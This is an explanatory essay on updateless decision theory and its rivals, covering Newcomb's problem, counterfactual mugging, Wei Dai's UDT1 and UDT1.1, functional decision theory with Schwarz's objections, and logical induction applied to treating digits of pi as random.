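# Updateless decision theory and signals that an agent treats as random

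## Predictors, priors and the meanings of "random"

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is about how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. An agent that follows it works out which complete plan of action looked best before it had observed anything, then carries out that plan whatever it observes. How good a plan looked then depends on which events were still uncertain and what odds the agent gave them. In most textbook problems the uncertain event is a coin toss, but anyone who hasn't computed a distant digit of pi can use that digit instead, with odd for heads and even for tails. However, whoever chooses the digit may have computed it first.

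### A card game

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a simple game that introduces most of the vocabulary. Alice receives a card at random, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is High. Alice pays *p*² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants *p* to be as low as possible. Bob pays *p*² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High. If he believes with probability *q* that the card is High, his expected loss is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so he does best by stating his true belief. They play only once. Bob is in the next room and can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

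Alice's *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before she looks at her card, here one half each for High and Low. *Updating* means replacing those with probabilities conditioned on what she has seen, using Bayes' law, P(*h*|*e*) = P(*e*|*h*)P(*h*)/P(*e*), for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*. In this game, seeing a Low card raises the probability of Low to 1. *Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines *expected utility* as the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Utility can be measured in dollars here. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two possible cards and two possible actions, Alice has four policies. Bob is a *predictor*, someone who forecasts what the agent would do and acts on the forecast.

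Suppose Alice looks, sees a Low card, and updates. If she shows it, Bob says *p* = 0 and she pays nothing, which is the best result the game offers. So she shows it. The trouble is that an Alice who reasons like this shows every Low card, and Bob knows it. When a card stays hidden he concludes that it is High, and she loses a full dollar. If Bob understands her policy, the costs come out like this:

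| Alice's policy | Cost with a High card | Cost with a Low card | Expected cost from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide both | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show both | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Show Low, hide High | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |
| Show High, hide Low | $1 | 0 | 50¢ |

Judged from the prior, always hiding the card is the best policy by a clear margin. Updateless decision theory requires Alice to follow it even when she holds a Low card, although she then pays a quarter that she could have kept by revealing the card. Demski and Garrabrant describe the theory as doing whatever one's earlier self would have committed to, and they call the card game equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In that problem, a predictor asks for money if a coin lands one way and, if it lands the other way, rewards only those who would have paid.

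Bob's skill makes the two ways of choosing give different answers. If he instead said one half whenever he couldn't see the card, showing Low and hiding High would cost Alice nothing with a Low card and 25¢ with a High one, an expected 12.5¢. That would be the best policy from the prior, and also what she would do if she looked first and updated. With the real Bob, what Alice pays when she holds a High card depends on what she would have done with a Low one. Once she has seen the High card and updated, she gives the Low case no weight.

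### Newcomb's problem

The best-known problem involving a predictor, Newcomb's problem, predates updateless decision theory by forty years. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, invented it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A Being has often predicted people's choices and, so far as anyone knows, has never been wrong. The player faces two boxes. Box 1 contains $1,000, and box 2 contains either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box 2. The Being put the million in box 2 if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. He did this before she chose, and she knows all of this.

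| | Being predicted "box 2 only" | Being predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take box 2 only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. Yet players who take both almost always get $1,000, while players who take one almost always get $1,000,000.

Causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard ways of evaluating an act, lead to different choices here. Both multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of the relevant state of the world *if* the agent performs the act, but "if" means something different in each. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the state is given that the agent has acted this way. If the Being is right with probability *r*, taking one box is worth *r* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − *r*) × $1,001,000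 + *r* × $1,000. At *r* = 0.99, that is $990,000 against $11,000. Causal decision theory uses how likely the state would be as an effect of the act. The player can't affect a prediction that has already been made, so the box has the same probability *m* of being full either way. Taking one box is then worth *m* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *m* is.

One-boxing has the higher evidential expected value whenever *r* is above 0.5005, so the Being needs to predict only slightly better than chance. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this figure when the magazine ran the puzzle in 1973. Martin Gardner printed Nozick's review of their letters the following year in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed to cheat or thought the set-up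 was impossible.

Nozick's case against the majority rests on a parallel. A man knows that his father is either S, who died young of an inherited disease, or T, who didn't carry it. The gene for the disease also makes people inclined toward scholarship. The man would somewhat prefer an academic life to professional baseball, but choosing it would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die in his thirties. So he takes up baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career doesn't change who his father was, and causal decision theorists think the one-boxer makes the same mistake. The parallel is a good one, but Nozick admitted that it doesn't settle the matter, because anyone who uses a clear case to decide an unclear one must also explain why the unclear case is less clear. One difference is that nobody in the disease story has predicted the man's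 deliberation and acted on the prediction.

Causal decision theorists say that one-boxers get more money because Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that a rational person would prepare beforehand by cultivating a disposition to take one box, but they hold that taking one box is still irrational once the moment comes. Adherents of updateless theory see no reason to separate the disposition worth having from the act worth doing. Some of Gardner's correspondents took a position in between. They would try to settle on one box if the Being made his forecast after they had started thinking about the problem, and would take both if he had made it earlier.

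### Three ways for an event to be random

Nozick's statement of Newcomb's problem in Gardner's column adds in parentheses that the Being leaves box 2 empty if he predicts that the player will base her choice on some random event. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, which calls the predictor by his usual name, Omega, objects that this makes the player's reward depend on how she decides as well as on what she decides. It suggests supposing instead that Omega can predict coin flips too. A coin flip is then random for the player but not for Omega. Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, argues that randomness is a special case of the unpredictability of a process. If he is right, it makes sense to ask for whom an event is unpredictable, and why. The second question has at least three different answers, and arguments about updateless choice go wrong when they conflate these answers.

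An event may be physically undetermined. The usual example is whether a particular radioactive atom decays in the next hour. The statistician David Spiegelhalter argues in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist* that almost all probabilities are judgements, not features of the world. He makes an exception for quantum events, where the mathematics indicates that events without causes can happen with fixed probabilities, though he notes an interpretation on which even these probabilities express a relation to other objects or observers. If the decay is undetermined, no one can know about it in advance, however clever or well equipped, but anyone standing next to a detector can know about it once the detector has clicked.

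An event may instead be settled without the agent knowing the outcome. Once a tossed coin has landed under a cup, there is no chance left in it, and the player's probability of one half describes her own ignorance. Scientific American's *The problem with failing to admit we don't know* recounts an exercise in which a questioner asks for the probability of heads before flipping a coin, again after flipping it and covering it unseen, and once more after looking at it himself. Most people say "50–50" all three times, with growing reluctance. They are right to do so, as long as the questioner's look doesn't affect what he says or does next. The contents of Newcomb's box 2 are also settled but unknown to the player. The physicist Mohan Kalelkar, writing to Gardner, wondered whether the box might resemble an electron in the two-slit experiment, neither full nor empty until someone opens it. Nozick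 replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. The player's decision seems unchanged, although the contents are now plainly settled and someone else knows them.

The remaining possibility is that a fact follows from things the agent already knows, but the agent has no time to work it out. For example, the definition of pi fixes all its digits, so someone who knows the definition but not a particular digit could work out the digit with a faster computer and no new observations. Uncertainty about such a fact is called *logical uncertainty*, and a mathematical fact that someone uses in place of a coin toss is called a *logical coin*.

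Logical uncertainty fits badly into the ordinary theory of probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a probability distribution gives probability 1 to anything that is logically true. An agent who obeys the theory therefore can't assign one half to the claim that a particular digit of pi is odd; she must assign 0 or 1, and has to know which is correct. L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, recognized this difficulty. In his example, which Ian Hacking took up, a person made to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Hacking thought the problem was entirely general because it concerns logical consequence itself.

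People assign such probabilities anyway, and can reason with them sensibly. Before he proposed updateless theory, Wei Dai put a puzzle to a mailing list. A universe contains twenty people. Ten of them are given the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten are all given the 100!-th digit of pi, whose position is a 158-digit number. You learn your own number, say 7, and have to guess the digit. Ross F. answered that your own number is right with probability 55 percent. Bayes' law gives the same result if each digit starts at one in ten. If the digit is 7, eleven of the twenty people hold a 7; if it is any of the other nine digits, only one does. The odds are therefore 11 to 9 in favour of 7, or 55 percent. So evidence can update a prior over a fact of arithmetic in the ordinary way. Dai also asked what principles justify doing this, and in 2019 Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining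 updateless theory with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Another party may know the outcome of the coin under the cup or the digit of pi while the agent still gives it even odds, because that party has lifted the cup or has a better computer. Perhaps nobody will ever compute Dai's digit, but a computer can quickly find digits that are impractical to work out with pencil and paper. The other party's knowledge does no harm by itself, but it matters when that party also decides which coin or digit the agent will face. Spiegelhalter sometimes asks an audience for the probability of heads and then reveals that his coin has two heads, to show that their "50–50" rested on trust in him. A digit of pi can't be doctored, but someone can search through many digits, skip the even ones, and offer a bet on an odd one.

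Newcomb devised a version of his problem that illustrates the same point. The predictor puts a slip of paper in box 2 with an expression for an integer on it, and the player gets the million only if the integer is prime. He writes a prime if and only if he predicts that she will take box 2 alone. Newcomb thought this was a difficulty for anyone who believes that the player's choice affects the earlier prediction, since no choice can make a number prime. Nozick replied on behalf of that view that the choice would only need to affect which expression the predictor wrote down. Whether or not backward causation is possible, the predictor decided which number to put on the slip, knowing whether it was prime, even though nobody decided whether that number is prime.

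A player who assigns a probability of one half only because they can't tell whether the number is prime has considered the arithmetic but ignored the predictor. If an agent judges its policy from a prior, what happens when someone else chose the event to which that prior gives even odds? How should the agent choose such an event when it has to pick one itself?

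## How updateless and timeless theories evaluate a policy

Updateless agents disagree with almost everyone else about a case involving a fair coin. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) set out the standard version on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this theory first appeared.

### Paying after the coin has landed

Omega, an honest agent that predicts well, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying, for instance by agreeing with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused.

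| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each side of the coin has a prior probability of one half, so a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950. An agent who updates on tails gives heads a probability of zero, so she compares only losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay.

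Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem, but both refuse to pay here. The causal theorist refuses because paying can't cause anything good. The evidential theorist may take her willingness to pay as strong evidence that Omega would have rewarded her on heads, but she refuses because she already knows that the coin didn't land heads.

Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor isn't very accurate. Evaluated from the prior, paying costs $50 on average. Each percentage point that a willingness to pay adds to the chance of a reward on heads is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50. So paying is the better policy if, on heads, Omega is more than one percentage point more likely to reward a payer than a refuser.

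An updating agent might pay for a different reason. If Omega predicts her choice by simulating her, she may wonder whether she is the simulation, in which case paying could win the real woman $10,000. But this reasoning makes her choice depend on how many simulations Omega runs. Suppose Omega asks for $101 on one side of the coin, pays only $100 on the other, and runs two simulations. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the real woman or either simulation, she puts the odds of being a simulation at two to one, and she pays because 2 × 100 is more than 101. Yet a policy of paying loses an average of 50¢ a round, however many simulations Omega runs.

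### Wei Dai's two versions

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagines himself as a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y on input X, then any other program that calls S, or a logically equivalent routine, with X also gets Y. Dai treats the whole world as such a program, in which S may run in several places. Omega's prediction is then another place where the output of S, or something closely tied to it, affects what happens.

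Dai's first version, now called UDT1, goes through these steps when it receives X:

1. Take each possible output Y in turn.
2. For each Y, assign probabilities to the ways the world might run if S returned Y on input X. Dai leaves this to a "mathematical intuition" whose workings he doesn't specify.
3. Multiply the utility of each way the world might run by its probability, and add up the results.
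4. Return the output with the highest total.

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister writes the expected utility of Y as EU<sub>X</sub>(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E). The sum runs over complete histories E, and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to each history. The agent never throws out the worlds that X contradicts and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Dai writes the mugging as a short program that starts the agent with $100 and runs once for each side of the coin. His Omega asks for the money on heads instead of tails, but this doesn't change the calculation. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on one side and $10,100 on the other, an average of $5,050. One that refuses has $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950. The agent learns from the input "tails" which of its outputs it is choosing, but doesn't change the weight it gives heads.

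An updateless agent can still use evidence, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red and receives a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Judged from the prior, the best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at first and four ninths after a red ball is drawn. Updating by Bayes' law gives the same numbers. Nobody predicts the agent in this example, and its answer after one sequence of draws does not affect its score after another, so the best overall policy gives the best answer at every point. Choosing a policy from the prior and updating can give different answers only when what the agent would do after one observation affects how well it does after a different one.

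In 2010 Dai found a flaw in UDT1. Omega copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently they get $10 each, and otherwise they get nothing. Suppose you are number 1. To evaluate A, you have to decide what choosing A on input 1 implies about the same code's output on input 2. If it implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that the other copy chooses B, then both options are worth $10 and you might as well take A. But copy 2 runs the same code and can reason the same way, so it takes A too, and neither of you gets any money.

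Dai's correction, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. The agent lists every map from inputs to outputs that it might carry out, works out how well each would do, and picks the best. Only then does it look up what that map gives for the input it has received. With two copies and two options there are four maps:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
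| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two maps tie for best, but the copies share the same code, so they break the tie the same way. Both choose, for example, the map in which copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. A UDT1 agent can also win if its designer gives it a mathematical intuition that copy 2 will answer B regardless, but then the designer has solved the problem for it.

When the agent knows how each possible world *w* would respond to each policy *f*, the quantity that UDT1.1 maximises is

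V(*f*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *f*),

where P is the prior. The policy appears inside the utility because a world that contains a predictor may turn out differently depending on what the agent would have done in some other world. No observation appears anywhere in the formula. As McAllister notes, an agent that remembers which map came out best never has to calculate an expected utility again.

Alice's card game shows the same flaw in UDT1 without any copying. Always hiding her card costs her 25¢ on average, and each of the other three policies costs 50¢. If she takes it for granted that she would show a High card, she expects to lose 50¢ whether she shows or hides a Low one. The same is true with High and Low swapped. So a UDT1 Alice who starts out expecting to show either card has no reason to change one choice by itself, although changing both would halve her expected loss. She finds the better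 policy by comparing all four at once. The computation this takes grows quickly with the number of possible observations, because two actions and twenty observations give more than a million policies.

Judging whole policies doesn't always favour paying. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that gives a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who predicts the agent perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. He writes to ask for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. His letter explains these conditions. An evidential decision theorist who receives the letter reasons that paying would mean there is no scandal, and so pays $100 million to avoid news of a $150 million loss. But whether the agent would pay affects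 only whether the researcher writes, not whether the scandal happens. Judged from the prior, a policy of paying loses $100.2 million on average (0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150), while a policy of refusing loses $0.6 million.

### Choosing the output of a computation

Dai wrote his proposal partly because he had given up waiting for Eliezer Yudkowsky to publish his timeless decision theory, which appeared in 2010. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) set out a related theory. In both theories, the agent thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed computation and asks which output would lead to the best result.

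Yudkowsky and Soares compare a player and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work properly, they both show 7336. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mental model of the player corresponds to the second calculator. When a functional decision theorist imagines her reasoning favouring both boxes, she also imagines the model's reasoning favouring both boxes and the million missing, so she takes one box.

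Many correlations don't work like this. One example is the smoking lesion, which has the same structure as Nozick's story of the hereditary disease. In this imaginary world, smoking does no harm, but a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. A functional decision theorist smokes, since the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. Yudkowsky had a good test for telling the two kinds of problem apart, which is whether a causal decision theorist would accept a binding commitment. She would eagerly commit to taking one box before the predictor makes a forecast, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because that wouldn't improve her chances of survival.

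Timeless decision theory handles Newcomb's problem, but its adherents and critics generally hold that it fails counterfactual mugging. In 2009, Yudkowsky himself listed the mugging among the problems he couldn't solve. The theory fails because a timeless agent still updates on what she sees. She can recognise that Omega has run her computation and that its forecast depends on her output. But the forecast matters only if the coin landed heads, and after seeing tails she gives heads no probability, so she considers only the $100 she would lose by paying.

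What functional decision theory implies here is harder to pin down. Its central formula is

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = the action *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

*P* is the agent's probability distribution, *G* a graph of what depends on what, *x* her observations and *V* the value of the outcome. The "do" means that she sets the output of her computation to *a* and works out what follows. Unlike in the corresponding formula for causal decision theory, she doesn't condition on having observed *x*, which only determines which output she is setting. If *P* is the prior, heads still has a probability of one half and she pays Omega. However, Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an agent's model of the world may be a distribution "updated on her observations thus far", and with such a *P* she refuses to pay.

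The first reading fits the rest of their paper better. They discuss a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. A functional decision theorist who sees the million still leaves the $1,000. In a footnote, they say they would rather have the agent choose among policies than among single actions, which brings their theory close to UDT1.1. Still, the claim that functional decision theory pays in the mugging depends on a choice about *P* that the formula leaves open.

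The theory has another gap, which its authors acknowledge. A computation has only one output for a given input, so imagining a different one means imagining something mathematically impossible, and they have no general account of how to do that. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and published his objections. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if the same holds here, supposing the wrong output implies both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million. The authors anticipate this objection and reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. That is true, but a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture holds has an easier task than an agent who has to evaluate an output she is nearly sure she won't produce.

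### Is the prior the right place to judge from?

The obvious objection to paying Omega is that paying $100 after tails gains you nothing. Nesov called handing over the money seemingly absurd. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* replied with a case in which Omega tells you it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would refuse if it asked you for $100. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and anyone who wants to be that sort of person has to pay when asked. Another commenter was not persuaded, because Omega had already tossed the coin and he had already lost.

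Yudkowsky and Soares develop the first commenter's thought into an argument from precommitment, which they apply to the transparent boxes. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both commit in advance to taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. Behaving this way also spares an agent the foresight, and often the money, that an actual commitment requires.

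In the mugging, almost anyone who heard of the game early enough would sign a contract to pay, but how early depends on the signer's decision theory. An evidential decision theorist would sign at any time before she saw the coin. A causal decision theorist would sign only if Omega hadn't yet examined her, since afterwards her signature couldn't change its forecast. So the argument has to assume a particular moment from which to judge, and a causal theorist may refuse to sign even before the toss, because Omega may have already examined her.

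A second argument concerns information. An agent who updates can expect to be worse off for learning something, although economists commonly assume that a rational agent never does, because she can always disregard what she learns. An evidential decision theorist facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. The same problem arises in Alice's game, with smaller sums. If she updates after looking at her card, her expected loss is 50¢. If Bob knew that she couldn't look, she could hide the card without seeing it and lose 25¢. An updating Alice should therefore pay up to 25¢ to have somebody cover her eyes, whereas an updateless Alice can look at the card and hide it anyway.

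Schwarz thinks that arguments like these answer the wrong question. Suppose you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. A functional decision theorist refuses, because blackmailers who can predict her tend to leave people like her alone. Schwarz finds this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. He has a better argument against the claim that functional decision theorists end up richer. Among people who face the blackmailer, those who pay come out far ahead, and among people whom Omega has asked for $100, those who refuse have $100 more. Functional decision theorists do better only if the comparison also includes situations that they avoided, or would have met if things had gone differently.

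Schwarz is willing to include those situations when asking what kind of agent an engineer should build. Even then, he says, the answer depends on the environment, since somebody might reward causal decision theorists and punish everyone else. An engineer could also get the same benefits by changing what the agent wants. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather ruin a blackmailer than pay him, and blackmailers who know this will stay away.

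This is a serious objection to paying Omega, but a weaker one to some of the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on, such as Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers her a lift into town in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99 percent accuracy. The hitchhiker values her life at $1 million. If the driver errs equally often in both directions, a policy of paying costs her $10,990 on average and a policy of refusing costs $990,000. Once in town, causal and evidential decision theorists would see nothing further to gain by paying, so the driver usually leaves them in the desert. A hitchhiker who does pay was probably rescued because she is someone who would. The person who pays Omega gets nothing back, and her loss benefits only the person she would have been if the coin had landed heads. Someone could therefore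 accept the argument from precommitment for the hitchhiker and still balk at paying Omega.

The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating these cases as cooperation with one's past self rather than as decision theory. The recommendations stay the same, but the post's author expects people to find them less absurd. The proposal makes it easier to see why somebody might pay, but it raises a new form of Schwarz's question, which is why she should cooperate with a past self who never actually asked her to.

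Chris Leong and a LessWrong contributor called cousin_it independently devised a symmetric version of the mugging that makes refusal look much worse. Omega tosses the coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who would pay in both cases nets $9,900 however the coin lands, while someone who would refuse in both cases gets nothing. Schwarz's complaint about unfair comparisons doesn't help the refuser here, because the payer ends up $9,900 richer after seeing the same result. Yet the reasoning that led to refusal in Nesov's problem still seems to apply, because the reward depends on what you would have done had the coin landed the other way, and handing over $100 now doesn't cause it.

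An updating agent still has one reason to pay. If she is sure that she would act the same way on heads and tails, paying now is evidence that she would have paid on the other side, so she can expect the reward. Omega can weaken this evidence by asking for $200 on tails and $100 on heads, which makes the two decisions less obviously the same. An agent who would pay on both sides still gains at least $9,800.

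The symmetric version is strong evidence for choosing whole policies, but it gives less support to paying in the original. An agent who adopts a policy only when it leaves her better off however the coin falls would pay in the symmetric version but refuse Nesov's Omega, where paying helps on heads and hurts on tails. To accept Dai's position, she would also have to weigh an actual loss against a gain that didn't happen, using the odds from before the toss. The symmetric version doesn't require this, because no one loses in it.

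Those odds also include the chance of meeting a different being. Another commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only when *p* is below about 0.33. An updateless agent can't dismiss No-mega because Omega is the one who turned up, as some replies did, since that would be updating on who turned up. The better reply from the same thread is that, without special evidence, another being who rewards payers is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out.

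The remaining input is the probability of one half assigned to the coin, which Nesov made harder to justify in a postscript. He asks readers to assume that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum multiverse. Heads was then hardly a physical possibility even before the toss, so the $4,950 figure depends entirely on the agent not having known this.

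## When a settled fact may be treated as random

Nesov's postscript describes a coin that was very unlikely to land heads, so the agent's even odds reflect only her ignorance. A digit of pi is a clearer example, because it is the same in every branch of any multiverse. An agent who wants to treat it as a coin flip needs a reason to think one half is the right probability, and ordinary probability theory can't provide that reason.

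### Why the ordinary theory leaves no room for doubt

Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this to the rule that if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Logicians count a true statement of arithmetic as implied by any statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. An agent must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, whether or not she has calculated it.

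Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls probabilities *coherent* if they obey the standard axioms of probability, one of which makes equivalent statements equally probable. Coherence allows uncertainty about statements that the axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor refute, but not about the digits of pi, which those axioms determine.

The usual argument for coherence is that a bookie can sell an incoherent bettor a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose her money. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with pointing out that the bettor would have to know all of mathematics to be safe from every possible bookie. A bookie needs only one logical fact that she doesn't know. For example, if she offers even odds on the parity of a digit, anyone who has computed the digit can take the winning side.

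Nobody knows every mathematical truth, and people still need odds on the ones they don't know. Yuan gives each value of the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi a probability of about one tenth, since he knows of no one with the computing power to find it. Before trying any divisors, he would give a large number *N* a probability of about 1/ln *N* of being prime, which is about one in 230 for a number near 10<sup>100</sup>. Some odds are clearly better than others. A person who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit is a 9 has made a mistake that Yuan hasn't. But both violate coherence, so coherence can't explain the difference.

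### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the bookie but limit his abilities. They imagine a reasoner who posts a price for every mathematical statement each day and must buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50¢ means a probability of one half. A slow *deductive process* publishes theorems over time. For example, by day *n* it might have published every theorem that can be proved in at most *n* characters from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers.

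The bookies become *traders*, programs that read the prices so far and place orders. On day *n*, a trader must produce its orders in time polynomial in *n*, meaning that some fixed power of *n* limits its running time. The trader's holdings are valued under every assignment of true and false to the statements, except assignments that the theorems published so far have ruled out. The trader *exploits* the prices if the resulting net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

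Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50¢ every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes out on day 10, the trader has risked no more than $5 and then makes 50¢ a day for ever. A *logical inductor* is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit in this way. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, summarise this as ruling out unbounded profits for any such strategy with finite risk tolerance, so a trader may still make a limited profit.

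The 2016 paper proves that an algorithm can compute such prices for any deductive process. Oscar Cunningham outlined the method in a comment on Yuan's post. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader would neither buy nor sell. It can always find them because the rules require each trader to change its orders continuously as prices change. Without this requirement, there might be no such price for a statement like "my price today is below 50¢". The statement is true at any price below 50¢, so everyone should buy it, and false at 50¢ or above, so everyone should sell it.

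### Digits of pi

The result relevant to coins concerns an infinite sequence of statements, φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on. A *weighting* gives each statement a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all zeros and ones, the weighting picks out an infinite subsequence, such as every third statement. A fraction makes a statement count in part. Only weightings that an efficient program can compute as it goes along matter here, and they may depend on the prices so far. For example, a weighting might pick out the statements priced above 12¢, with the cutoff slightly blurred so that the weights depend continuously on the prices.

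Let T<sub>i</sub> be 1 if φ<sub>i</sub> is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is *pseudorandom with frequency p* if, for every such weighting *w*,

(w<sub>1</sub>T<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>T<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) → *p* as *n* grows.

In other words, no efficient way of choosing statements from the sequence yields a long-run share of truths other than *p*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches *p* if the sequence has this property, the axioms prove or refute every statement in it, and a program can write out the *n*th statement in time polynomial in *n*.

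"Logical Induction" gives an example that uses the fast-growing Ackermann function. The *n*th statement is that the digit of pi at position Ack(*n*, *n*) is a 7. In the function's standard form, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number far too long to write out. Each statement is short because it only defines the position, but checking it soon becomes infeasible. If no efficient weighting can pick out positions where sevens are more or less common, the price on day *n* approaches 10¢.

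Suppose the price kept falling to 8¢ or less, and a trader bought a share each time. A thousand shares would cost at most $80, and about a hundred of them would pay a dollar each, leaving a profit of at least $20. If the price kept rising to 13¢ instead, the trader could sell a thousand shares for $130 and expect to pay out about $100. The same reasoning rules out pricing every unproved statement at 50¢, since a trader selling these shares would make an average profit of 40¢ on each.

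The trader's purchases are a weighting that an efficient program can compute from the prices, so by assumption a tenth of the shares it buys pay out, even if the reasoner tries to underprice only the statements that will turn out false. Because these digits take so long to check, a trader who bought every day could run up unlimited debt before any share paid out. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unresolved share in total. It waits for the deductive process to settle old purchases before it makes new ones, which keeps its possible losses small while its profits grow without limit. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price can stray from 10¢ by any given margin only finitely many times.

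Each digit is fixed throughout. The price of any one statement about a digit is 10¢ while the answer is still too hard to compute, and it eventually goes to $0 or $1 as the deductive process proves or disproves the statement.

This example wouldn't work with ordinary digit positions, because a program can calculate the *n*th digit of pi in time polynomial in *n*. A trader can therefore have the answer by day *n*, and a logical inductor learns to price statements about that digit correctly by then.

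### What the theorem doesn't settle

Whether a sequence is pseudorandom depends on which weightings are allowed, and so on how much computing power is assumed. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time for convenience. With slower traders, their construction would give a less capable inductor, and more sequences would count as pseudorandom. Fair coin tosses almost surely pass the test at any of these levels. The digits at Ackermann positions pass only if nobody has an efficient way to predict them, which is an assumption. It isn't even known whether pi is *normal*, meaning that all strings of digits of the same length occur equally often in the long run. A proof of normality wouldn't be enough either, because the Ackermann positions are so sparse that they could all hold sevens without affecting those frequencies.

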